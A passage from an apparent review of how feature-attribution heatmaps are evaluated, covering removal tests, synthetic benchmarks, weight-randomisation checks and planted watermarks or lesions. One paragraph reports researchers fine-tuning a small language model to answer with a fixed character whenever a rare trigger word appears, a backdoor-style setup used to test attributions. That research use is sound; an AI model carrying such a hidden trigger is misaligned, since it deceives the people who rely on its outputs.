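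Even within a single dataset, most measures ranked the methods quite differently from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend testing on one's own data, always including a random map, and using statistical tests that compare methods image by image.

### Heatmaps trained to pass the test

Møller and colleagues optimise for the tests. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce heatmaps for a fixed classifier, with what is in effect the insertion score as the objective. During training, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest and adjusts the second network to preserve the classifier's original prediction.

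On 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the highest average score (insertion minus deletion) at 0.494. RISE scored 0.422 and IG 0.374. It came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other. On ConvNeXt, one of the four, the order of three methods stayed the same under three replacement values:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
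| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| IG | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

This ranking is more stable than the one Picard and colleagues found, but it covers only three methods with large gaps between them. Ra-NEM was also trained with the same three kinds of replacement, so we can't tell how much of its score reflects faithfulness and how much reflects that training. According to Cai and colleagues, Wang and Wang have shown that optimising a removal test directly can produce orderings that change the prediction as much as possible without reflecting how the model normally works.

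Møller and colleagues also ran other checks. When they randomised the classifier's weights, Ra-NEM's heatmaps changed almost completely, so the heatmaps are not simply outlines of the object in the picture. A test with a replacement value that Ra-NEM never trained on would be a better way to check for other kinds of failure.

### What a removal test can establish

With suitable controls, a removal test can support the narrow claim that, on the tested images, overwriting the pixels a method ranks highest changes the tested model's output more than overwriting the same number of other pixels in a similar pattern. This is evidence that the heatmap depends on what the model uses.

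If a classifier relies on the hospital's printed mark, the heatmap that highlights the mark should get the best deletion score, so a good score is not evidence about the disease. It also doesn't show whether the attributions have the right sizes, because the test uses only their order.

A correct heatmap can get a bad score when features are redundant. Suppose a classifier reports disease if an X-ray contains either a lesion or the mark, and a particular X-ray has both. Removing the lesion leaves the output unchanged, because the mark is enough. Even if the heatmap correctly splits the credit between them, the test would show no drop until both were gone. Such redundancy is another possible reason why removing the lesion did not consistently lower the classifier's confidence in the experiment by Geiger and colleagues.

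The results above suggest several controls:

- Score the same method's heatmap for a different image as well. It has the same texture and the same preference for the middle of the frame, but it carries no information about the image being tested. A map of independent random pixels controls for neither.
- Use at least two replacement values that remove information in different ways, including one that no method in the comparison uses as its baseline. For DNA there is no neutral letter to fall back on, which makes this control even more important.
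- Report the model's output on a fully replaced input. If a blank image still gets a disease score of 0.6, much of the curve describes the blank image.
- Give the score for the first 15% or 30% of pixels separately, since the later steps use the strangest images.
- Compare class-specific methods only with other class-specific methods.
- Compare methods on the same images, pair by pair, and give confidence intervals for the differences. The swap between the two best methods on breast MRI would probably not have counted as a finding under this rule.

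If the ranking stays the same under all of these, it applies to that model and that kind of data. If it changes with the replacement value, the paper should report the ranking for each value.

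## Synthetic data with known answers

Removal tests can't show which attribution method is best for a network like ResNet50, because nobody knows which pixels the network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the data, the model or both, so they know the right answer before computing any attributions. They can do this in three ways, which produce different kinds of ground truth.

| Approach | What researchers do | What the ground truth describes |
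|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | Generate data in which only certain features carry the label, then train a model | The data |
| Handwritten model | Set the model's weights themselves | The model, relative to a chosen baseline |
| Intervention on the generator | Train a model, generate the same case without one part, and measure the change in output | The model's response to losing that part |

Suppose researchers draw artificial X-rays in which a white disc always means disease. They know that the disc indicates the label, but a network trained on these images might rely only on the disc's top edge. If they write the network themselves so that it adds up the white pixels, they know what it uses. If they train it in the normal way, they can redraw the same X-ray without the disc and measure how far the network's output falls. The drawing program fills in whatever was behind the disc, so they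 don't have to choose a replacement value.

### Shapes hidden in noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted two shapes from the game Tetris, a T and an L, in noisy images of 64 by 64 pixels. They set four problems:

- Linear: the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are the same, but they scale the background noise instead of adding to it.
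- Moving: a T or an L can appear anywhere, in any of four orientations.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

The background was independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other, or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, and kept those that reached 80% accuracy. They then scored 16 attribution methods, using a baseline of zero where a method needed one. As controls, they scored four maps that don't use the model: random values, the image itself and the outputs of two edge filters.

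One score, precision, is the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the shapes. The other measures how far the attribution would have to move to land on the shapes. Clark and colleagues scale this second score by the longest distance in the image, so even a random map scores well above zero.

No method scored best in every setting, and most scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly every attribution method on the distance score when the shapes moved and in the XOR problem. This is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems, because Clark and colleagues blurred the noise much more than the shapes, so almost all the sharp edges belong to the shapes. On precision, most methods beat the controls in most settings.

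The lower scores on smoothed noise fit the prediction that pixels near a shape act as suppressor variables, which a network can use to cancel the noise on the shape itself. But the signal strength changed too, because Clark and colleagues chose it separately for each background. In the multiplicative problem, the shapes had a weight of 0.64 with independent noise and only 0.04 with smoothed noise. Only the XOR problem used the same weight for both.

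### Networks written by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests. In one network, one feature can cancel another. Their example is a normal temperature, which would usually lower a patient's predicted risk but should count for less if the patient has just taken a drug for fever. In another network, a category determines the weight of a number, as when salary counts differently for old and young applicants.

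They also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored the attributions against the same answers. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the methods; lower is better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features.

| Method | Cancellation, handwritten | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, handwritten | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
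| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| IG | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

Shapley sampling does much better than IG on the handwritten cancellation network, but the two perform about equally well on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues explain that cancellation sets a neuron in the handwritten network to zero, which eliminates the gradient. They suspect that a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many neurons, so some gradient remains.

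Even with fixed weights and a fixed baseline, more than one attribution can be correct. For example, if a number x has weight 1 in category 0 and weight 3 in category 1, the output for x = 2 in category 1 is 6. To explain this output, Lee and colleagues first set x to zero, which lowers the output by 6, and then reset the category, which changes nothing. Their correct answer is 6 for x and 0 for the category. Shapley values average over both orders and give 4 and 2. The benchmark counts this as an error, although 4 and 2 are correct by the definition of Shapley values.

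Another network tests features for which zero is a meaningful value, such as a heart rate of 0, because a zero baseline can miss them. Lee and colleagues say a good method should give such a feature a non-zero attribution. But they calculate the correct answer by setting the feature to zero, so under their formula, a method that gives the heart rate no attribution gets a perfect score.

Handwritten networks are good at exposing faulty software. In one of them, some inputs raise the score of every class equally and so have no effect on the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs an attribution of zero, but the version in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place. Correcting it brought the error to zero.

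### Birds without wings

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on the combination of beak, wings, tail and other parts. They reduce the birds to white silhouettes on black, train a ResNet50 to recognise 47 species, and use the image generator to remove one part at a time. The true importance of a part is how far the score for the species falls when that part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images aren't new to the network.

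They also trace each bird's outline to make a time series, and they build a tabular dataset with three features. For the tabular data, they measure a feature's importance by lowering its value by one hundredth of its range. The overlap score in the table below is 1 if the attributions match the true importance exactly. The ranking score measures whether important pixels outrank randomly chosen ones, and 0.5 is chance.

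| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, ranking | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | not tested |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| IG | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |

On the silhouettes, the same LIME heatmaps come first on the ranking score and last on the other score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the good ranking score to the software that divides each image into patches before LIME runs. The software easily separates the bird from the background because one is white and the other black. LIME then assigns almost no importance to the background, but it still does badly at distinguishing a wing from a tail.

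The plain gradient scores almost perfectly in the table largely because the test measures the effect of a change of one hundredth, which is almost a derivative. IG scores lower because, with its baseline of zero, it usually explains a much larger change than the one tested.

On the time series, RISE had the best overlap, at 0.522, and KernelSHAP had 0.007. KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, while RISE masked whole stretches. The classifier was mediocre, with an F1 of 0.63, but the ground truth is still valid because it describes what the classifier does, whether or not its predictions are correct.

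### Synthetic and real rankings compared

Few benchmarks test the same methods on both synthetic and real data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) does so for tabular data. Its synthetic tasks have 20 features, five or six of which determine the class through a linear rule, a nonlinear rule or products of features. The paper uses rank correlation to compare attributions with the true rule.

For real data, he uses ROAR on two public data sets, Adult (income) and Credit (credit card default). He averages each method's attributions into a single ranking of features and replaces removed features with their means. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, and lower is better.

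| Method | Linear ↑ | Nonlinear ↑ | Products ↑ | Adult ↓ | Credit ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

The methods rank differently on the synthetic and real data. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is first on all three synthetic tasks, last on Adult and third on Credit. LIME is last on two of the synthetic tasks and first on Credit. However, the real-data scores differ by at most 0.010. The two tests also measure different things, since the synthetic tasks score the explanation of each record and ROAR scores one ranking for the whole data set. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features on the real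 data, but he didn't include a random ranking, so the scores would look much the same if none of the methods found anything useful.

AGOP-IxG's lead on synthetic data also needs careful interpretation, because the correct answers for the two nonlinear tasks have almost the same form as the method itself. Katakam computes those answers as gradient times input on the true rule. AGOP-IxG multiplies a feature's distance from its mean by a filtered gradient, and the filter keeps only directions in which the gradient is large across the training set.

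More importantly, the correct answer describes the rule, not the network. On the nonlinear tasks, the network fitted noisy training labels perfectly but classified only about 85% of new records correctly. It had therefore learned accidental patterns in the training data, probably including some in features unrelated to the class. An attribution that gives those features some credit may describe the network faithfully, and a filter that removes them may make the description less accurate.

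### Whether the model uses the planted feature

Rawal and colleagues (2025), cited by Baer (2026) in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for generating time series with planted patterns, object that synthetic evaluation doesn't reflect the decision boundary a model has learned. This weakness affects any benchmark that trains a model on a planted signal, including the shapes in XAI-TRIS and Katakam's tasks. The objection applies less to a handwritten network, whose boundary is known, or to the birds, where the test measures the trained network's own response.

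Researchers usually argue that a model must use the planted feature if only that feature carries the label and the model is nearly always right. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. They place circles, squares and triangles on busy drawings, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, and their networks reach about 99% accuracy on new images. This is good evidence that the networks use something about the shapes. But a network might recognise a square from its corners, and a map that highlighted only the corners would then be faithful but score lower for missing the rest of the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues also use overlap with the whole shape to judge other tests of attributions, so if the networks use only part of the shape, those judgements are affected too.

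In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted objects in the centre and at the edge of each image and intended both to matter. But a network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A benchmark that counted both sets of objects as correct would have penalised a faithful attribution for leaving out the ones in the centre.

Baer also argues, without testing it, that the generator can create shortcuts by accident. An example is easy to construct. Suppose one class of time series has a bump that raises 30 of 100 time steps by 3, and the other has an oscillation whose ups and downs cancel. If the software then subtracts each series' own mean, the rest of the series drops by 0.9 in the first class and doesn't change in the second. A model could classify every series from this difference without using the bump or the oscillation.

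### Correlated features and scattered signals

Synthetic features are often independent, unlike most real ones. XAI-TRIS provides the most direct evidence here that correlation matters, because performance drops when smoothed noise replaces independent noise. The signal strength also changes, however, so the size of correlation's effect is hard to judge.

Correlation can also make the correct answer ambiguous. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) built four data sets with independent features and a fifth in which some features cause the label and others only correlate with it. The fifth has 7 relevant features if only causes count, and 81 if correlated features count too. A medical researcher looking for a treatment target would presumably want the causes, but a model trained to predict the label may not rely on them if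 the other features predict it just as well.

Planted signals also tend to be small and sharply localized. Before blurring, one Tetris shape covers about 2% to 6% of the image. A tumour may look like that, but a disease that slightly changes the texture of both lungs doesn't, and a sharp outline would describe it poorly. None of these image benchmarks tests a faint signal spread over most of the picture, so the claim that their rankings would change for such a signal is untested.

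Passemiers and colleagues tested sparse signals by hiding two to six relevant features among as many as 2,048, with only 1,000 records. Attributions from neural networks were far from reliable when the relevant features were few and acted together, while importance scores from random forests were more reliable on average. The attribution methods may not be entirely at fault. With twice as many features as records, a network may fail to learn the rule, and then even a perfect attribution of that network would miss the right features.

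### Known baselines and small models

In synthetic data, the right baseline is often obvious. The birds are on a black background, so a pixel value of zero means that nothing is there. Zhang and colleagues use handwritten networks that count coloured pixels in images that all have the same background colour. Clinical data has no such baseline for blood glucose.

The advantage is largest when the ground truth and the method share a baseline. Lee and colleagues use zero for both in most of their tests. On their simplest network, a weighted sum, IG with an average record as its baseline would correctly explain the difference from average but still get a lower score. Their benchmark can therefore show that IG works with a zero baseline, but not whether zero is a sensible choice.

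Zhang and colleagues imitate one difficulty of using baselines on real data, which is that a trained network may respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar image. They add random connections to their network that become active only when an image contains a colour outside the designed set, so a baseline or replacement in such a colour produces unpredictable output.

Most of the models are also tiny by current standards. Passemiers and colleagues used two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the convolutional network in XAI-TRIS has at most 32 filters per layer. Clark and colleagues found that different architectures gave quite different maps for the same problem.

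Lee and colleagues also trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds, with backgrounds balanced across classes. IG put 95% of its attribution on the shape for the convolutional network and 68% for the transformer. The test can't distinguish whether the transformer used the background more or IG describes transformers less well. These results are evidence that architecture matters, but none of the benchmarks varies only the size of a model, so the effect of size is still a guess.

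### What a failure on an easy case means

Zhang and colleagues offer the best defence of synthetic tests, which is that a method that is unfaithful in a simple setting with a known answer may well be unreliable in harder ones. The claim is modest because it doesn't require synthetic data to resemble real data. A developer who sees a method fail on a small network has a reason to distrust it on a chest X-ray until someone explains the failure.

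It matters why a method fails on synthetic data, because some failures carry over to real data and others don't. Captum's misplaced normalisation step would distort attributions on any classifier it applies to. LIME did badly on the Tetris shapes at 64 by 64 pixels but better at 8 by 8, which suggests a problem with its settings at the larger size. IG looked about three times worse on the handwritten cancellation network than on the trained networks. Handwritten networks can be unusually hard for gradient-based methods, even when they are easy for a person to understand.

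Success on these tests is much weaker evidence than failure. IG had zero error on six of the eight handwritten networks. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to reply with one fixed character whenever a prompt contained a rare trigger word. On a version tuned so hard that it lost much of its general ability, removing one word at a time put essentially all of the attribution on the trigger word, while IG put about 4% there. On a version that kept its general ability, removing words put only about 8% on the trigger word, and IG's share was slightly below zero.

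## Real images with planted features, and models altered on purpose

Researchers know which features should matter in a synthetic image, but most synthetic images look very little like an X-ray. They can instead use real images and control either a feature in the images or the model. Some plant a feature, such as a watermark, and decide how often it appears with each label. Others leave the images alone, change the model and check whether the attributions change too. Both approaches provide a weaker ground truth than the correct score for every pixel, for example that a region should matter more to one model than to another.

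### Replacing the weights with random numbers

If an attribution method describes a model, its maps should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this minimal requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with random numbers, working back from the layer nearest the output towards the input in 17 steps. At each step, they compared the maps with the originals.

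In a second test, they shuffled the training labels of small image data sets and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. A network trained on shuffled diagnoses learns nothing general about disease, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharp, attractive maps. Those maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like an edge detector's output.

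After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients (IG) and gradient times input. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also stayed similar. But when the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

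The outline remains largely because the baseline is black, which gives black pixels zero attribution in any network, trained or random. In an image of a white digit on a black background, most of the map is therefore zero whatever the weights are.

### What the randomisation tests can rule out

Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that IG passes the test if the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the correlation for IG fell close to zero once the last layer was random. The signs matter in practice because a doctor needs to know whether a feature raised or lowered a risk score, and a map of absolute values doesn't show this.

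Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected the results of sanity checks. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond differently. In one, each image paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the object from the first group determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

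Yona and Greenfeld's result disproves the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether. It is weaker evidence that the method is as good as plain gradients, because they present example maps rather than scores, and the original tests came with a warning against judging maps by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with using these tests to rank methods. A common way to compare two maps is structural similarity (SSIM), which multiplies a term for average brightness by

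(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated noise maps, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero and the "method" gets an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers change. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the network can't respond to it, whatever the upper layers do. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original outputs, so the attributions should have stayed similar too.

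Even without skip connections, strongly active regions tend to contribute more than weakly active ones. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single neuron with random weights. If one group of inputs is five times as active as another of the same size and makes a positive total contribution, the less active group contributes more only about 6% of the time.

They also ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the 30 highest-ranked regions of each. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and IG, the reverse of the randomisation result. This isn't conclusive either, because Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges and blurring destroys them, so replacing regions with a blur may have favoured it.

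Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test. A method fails if its maps never change, because such maps can't help anyone debug a model, but even a complete change doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Some papers still infer too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this as a sign that its maps are faithful to the model, although random noise would also pass.

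### Dogs pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM benchmark by pasting objects cut from photographs into pictures of scenes. It contains 100,000 images covering every combination of ten object types and ten scene types. They trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then tested both on images missing either the object or the scene.

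| Test images | Accuracy of the object classifier | Accuracy of the scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object only, on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Chance is 10%, so the object classifier depends on the object and the scene classifier can classify without it. A planted feature alone doesn't provide this ground truth about the models. An attribution method should therefore give the object more credit in the object classifier than in the scene classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference among the feature attribution methods.

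Yang and Kim also varied how informative an object was. They trained ten scene classifiers, with a dog in every image of one scene class, then two classes, and so on up to all ten. The dog is a perfect cue for bamboo forests when it appears only there, and becomes less informative as it appears in more classes. Its measured importance fell abruptly. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when it appeared in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points when it appeared in seven or more. Grad-CAM followed this pattern closely, while Guided Backpropagation outlined the dog in every model.

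The second measure compares the attribution given to the same region of an image with and without a pasted object. For a scene classifier, a pasted dog should receive less attribution than the trees it covers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced this result most often, and random guessing would produce it half the time.

For a third measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the dog's pixels until adding the dog barely changed the classifier's outputs. With most methods, the dog still received much more attribution than the scenery it covered in over 80% of images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM were again the exceptions. Yang and Kim count the high attributions to the dog as false positives, but some may be faithful. If the dog's head raises the score by 2 and its body lowers it by 2, the output stays the same although the network responds to both. Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, which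 would hide this cancellation.

### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

A network may ignore a planted feature if the rest of the image predicts the label well enough. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark that paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds. A network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, but the benchmark's designers expected attributions to fall only on the background.

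They solve this by randomizing the labels. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a network that uses only the original image has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. They then add a feature that matches the new labels. With r = 0.5, the original image doesn't help predict the new labels, so a network that gets 95% of them right must be using the planted feature.

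Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species. The planted feature was a watermark, noise, blur, or a change in brightness or hue, confined to part of the image. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and in those 70 they expected nearly all of the attribution to fall on the altered region. None of the five methods they tried came consistently close. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, an average of 69% of SHAP's attribution fell there, compared with 40% for a random map.

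Zhou and colleagues count every region that any class's feature could occupy as a correct place for attribution, because a missing feature can also be informative. If a watermark appears at the top of the image in one class and at the bottom in the other, a network can recognise the second class because nothing is at the top, so attribution to the empty top edge may be correct.

Even so, having 100% of the attribution fall inside the planted feature may be the wrong target. To tell whether someone has brightened a patch, a network may have to compare the patch with its surroundings. The surroundings then act as a suppressor variable, like the blank sample in the blood-marker example, and some attribution outside the patch would be faithful. This matters less for a watermark, which a network can recognise by its shape.

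### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A planted feature's score, large or small, means little without a comparison. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) provides one by planting the same watermark in three roles. It starts from a well-known result by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who saw a photographer's watermark highlighted in the heatmaps of a horse classifier and concluded that the classifier relied on it. Clark and colleagues ask whether the heatmaps would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

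They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three versions of the data:

- Confounded: a translucent logo appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: it appears on half of each.
- No watermark: it never appears in training.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random data splits and five starting points for each split. The confounded networks clearly used the logo. Their AUROC was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced networks scored about 0.89 on both.

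The study's first measure is relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average absolute attribution per pixel inside the watermark / average absolute attribution per pixel in the whole image

A value of 1 means that the watermark's pixels get no more than their proportional share of the attribution. The table gives the average for cat images with the logo added. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. ε and αβ are two of its rules for doing this. Deconvolution is a relative of Guided Backpropagation.

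| Map | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| The image itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the logo, the same pixels scored between 0.97 and 1.24 for all five attribution methods. The logo therefore received high attribution whatever its role in training, and the highest in networks trained without it. An edge filter, which doesn't use the network, scored about as high as IG did for the confounded and balanced networks. Results were similar when the logo's position varied.

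Across the three settings, the presence of the logo in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been informative in training (confounded versus balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. This smaller figure includes images without the logo, where the scores barely differ, so it understates the difference on images that have one. Adding the logo to a cat image raised LRP-αβ's score by 1.10 in confounded networks and 0.79 in balanced ones. For IG, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. The attributions respond to what the network learned, but too weakly for a user to notice from a single heatmap.

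#### Changes in lightness

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole images in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded data, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced data, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

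The networks received each image as hue, lightness and saturation channels. The second measure, relative importance on lightness (RIL), divides the absolute attribution to the lightness channel by the average for the three channels. For every method except Deconvolution, RIL increased with image brightness, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution came closest to the desired behaviour. Its RIL rose for both dark and bright images in the confounded networks, where lightness was informative, and didn't vary with lightness in the others.

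#### The part played by a zero baseline

Clark and colleagues explain their results by salience, meaning that bright or high-contrast structures get high attribution scores whatever the model has learned. The zero (black) baseline could produce much of the same pattern for several of the methods. IG scales each pixel's score by its distance from black. Gradient SHAP estimates Expected Gradients, so with a single black baseline it estimates the same quantity as IG. LRP-ε is equivalent to gradient times input on some networks of this type. A bright logo is far from black, so all three methods tend to give it a large score.

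Another experiment in the study supports this explanation. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks, which performed as well as before. A baseline of zero was now a white image, and the bright logo was close to it. For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the logo now lowered RIW instead of raising it. The same happened for IG in the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the logo extra attribution, as did the edge filter, so the baseline can't explain all of the results.

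The lightness result is also consistent with this. In a linear model with a zero baseline, the attribution to lightness is proportional to lightness. The brightened images had an average lightness of about two thirds and the darkened ones about one third, so the attribution would be about twice as large for the brightened images even if the model had learned nothing about lightness.

The study used only a zero baseline, so its results may not apply to other baselines. The same photograph without the logo could serve as a baseline, but a developer who has both versions can compare the network's outputs on them directly.

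#### Uninformative features can still affect the model

The study tests whether attributions find features that are informative in the data, which may differ from the features a network uses. A balanced network may use the logo as a suppressor variable to recover the animal underneath, and a faithful attribution would then highlight the logo. A network that has never seen a logo may respond strongly to its edges, and the AUROC of those networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. Clark and colleagues don't report how much the logo changed individual predictions, so their results can't distinguish unfaithful maps from faithful maps of a network that reacts to the logo.

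The study also discarded the signs of the attributions, which mattered so much in the randomisation tests. In a confounded network, the logo should push the output towards "dog" in every image, while in a balanced one it may push the output in different directions in different images. A signed version of RIW might therefore distinguish the two networks better. The study tested only one type of small convolutional network, with the software's default settings.

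Even so, a developer who sees a bright watermark on a heatmap can't conclude that the model has learned a shortcut, because a harmless watermark looks much the same. The earlier results also need to be compared with the attribution given to uninformative features. When SHAP put 69% of its attribution on 40% of a bird photograph, the average pixel in that region got 1.7 times the average for the whole image. IG and Gradient SHAP gave an uninformative logo about as much.

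### Artificial lesions in real scans

Medical researchers can, in the same way, draw an artificial lesion into a real scan, train a classifier to detect it or to tell two kinds of lesion apart, and compare the attributions with the pixels they changed. The surrounding anatomy is real, and the researchers know the lesion's exact outline, whereas two radiologists may outline a natural tumour differently.

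Oliveira and colleagues built a benchmark of this type in 2024, using MRI scans with artificial lesions to study how pre-training affects attributions. Pre-training a network means training it on another task, such as classifying photographs, before training it on the scans. Clark and colleagues cite this work among several studies that controlled all the information relevant to the label and still found substantial attribution outside the correct region.

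A network may use only part of the lesion, as with the planted shapes in synthetic images, and a faithful map would then score lower. Pre-training makes this harder to judge because it can change both the features a network uses and its gradients.

A planted feature that stands out adds a bias in the opposite direction. If the artificial lesion is brighter than the tissue around it, IG with a black baseline will tend to highlight it even if the classifier hardly uses it, and so will an edge filter. Clark and colleagues warn that visible lesions may inflate benchmark scores, and call for planted features that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings.

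A benchmark can measure this bias with a few additions:

- Score the image itself and an edge filter alongside the attribution methods.
- Train a second classifier on scans where the lesion is equally common in both classes, and report how much the attribution to the lesion falls.
- Repeat the test with dark lesions, or with a baseline that isn't black.
- Remove the lesion from each test scan and record the change in the classifier's output, so that there is ground truth about the model as well as the data.

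The last step is easy here because the original scan still exists. For a natural tumour, someone would have to generate a healthy version of the scan, which would bring in all the problems of counterfactual baselines.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in all these tests, a hospital checking a new classifier usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models that verifiably relied on a planted artefact and asked whether explanations would reveal it to someone who didn't know about it. They tested feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and explanations that rank training examples by influence.

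The explanations tested were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use, as we would expect from the watermark study. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may reveal unknown artefacts, and proposes a way to score every type of explanation on how well it does this.

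The blurred background may be closer to real shortcuts than a watermark is. One hospital's scanner may give slightly lower contrast across the whole image, and patients too ill to stand may have their X-rays taken lying down, which changes many parts of the picture. Planted features test attribution methods against real textures and anatomy, which synthetic images lack, but most of them are small, uniform and easy for a network to learn. A method that finds a printed mark in an X-ray could still miss a difference in contrast, and a heatmap might not show the difference clearly even if every pixel's score were correct.

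## Medical images compared with expert annotations

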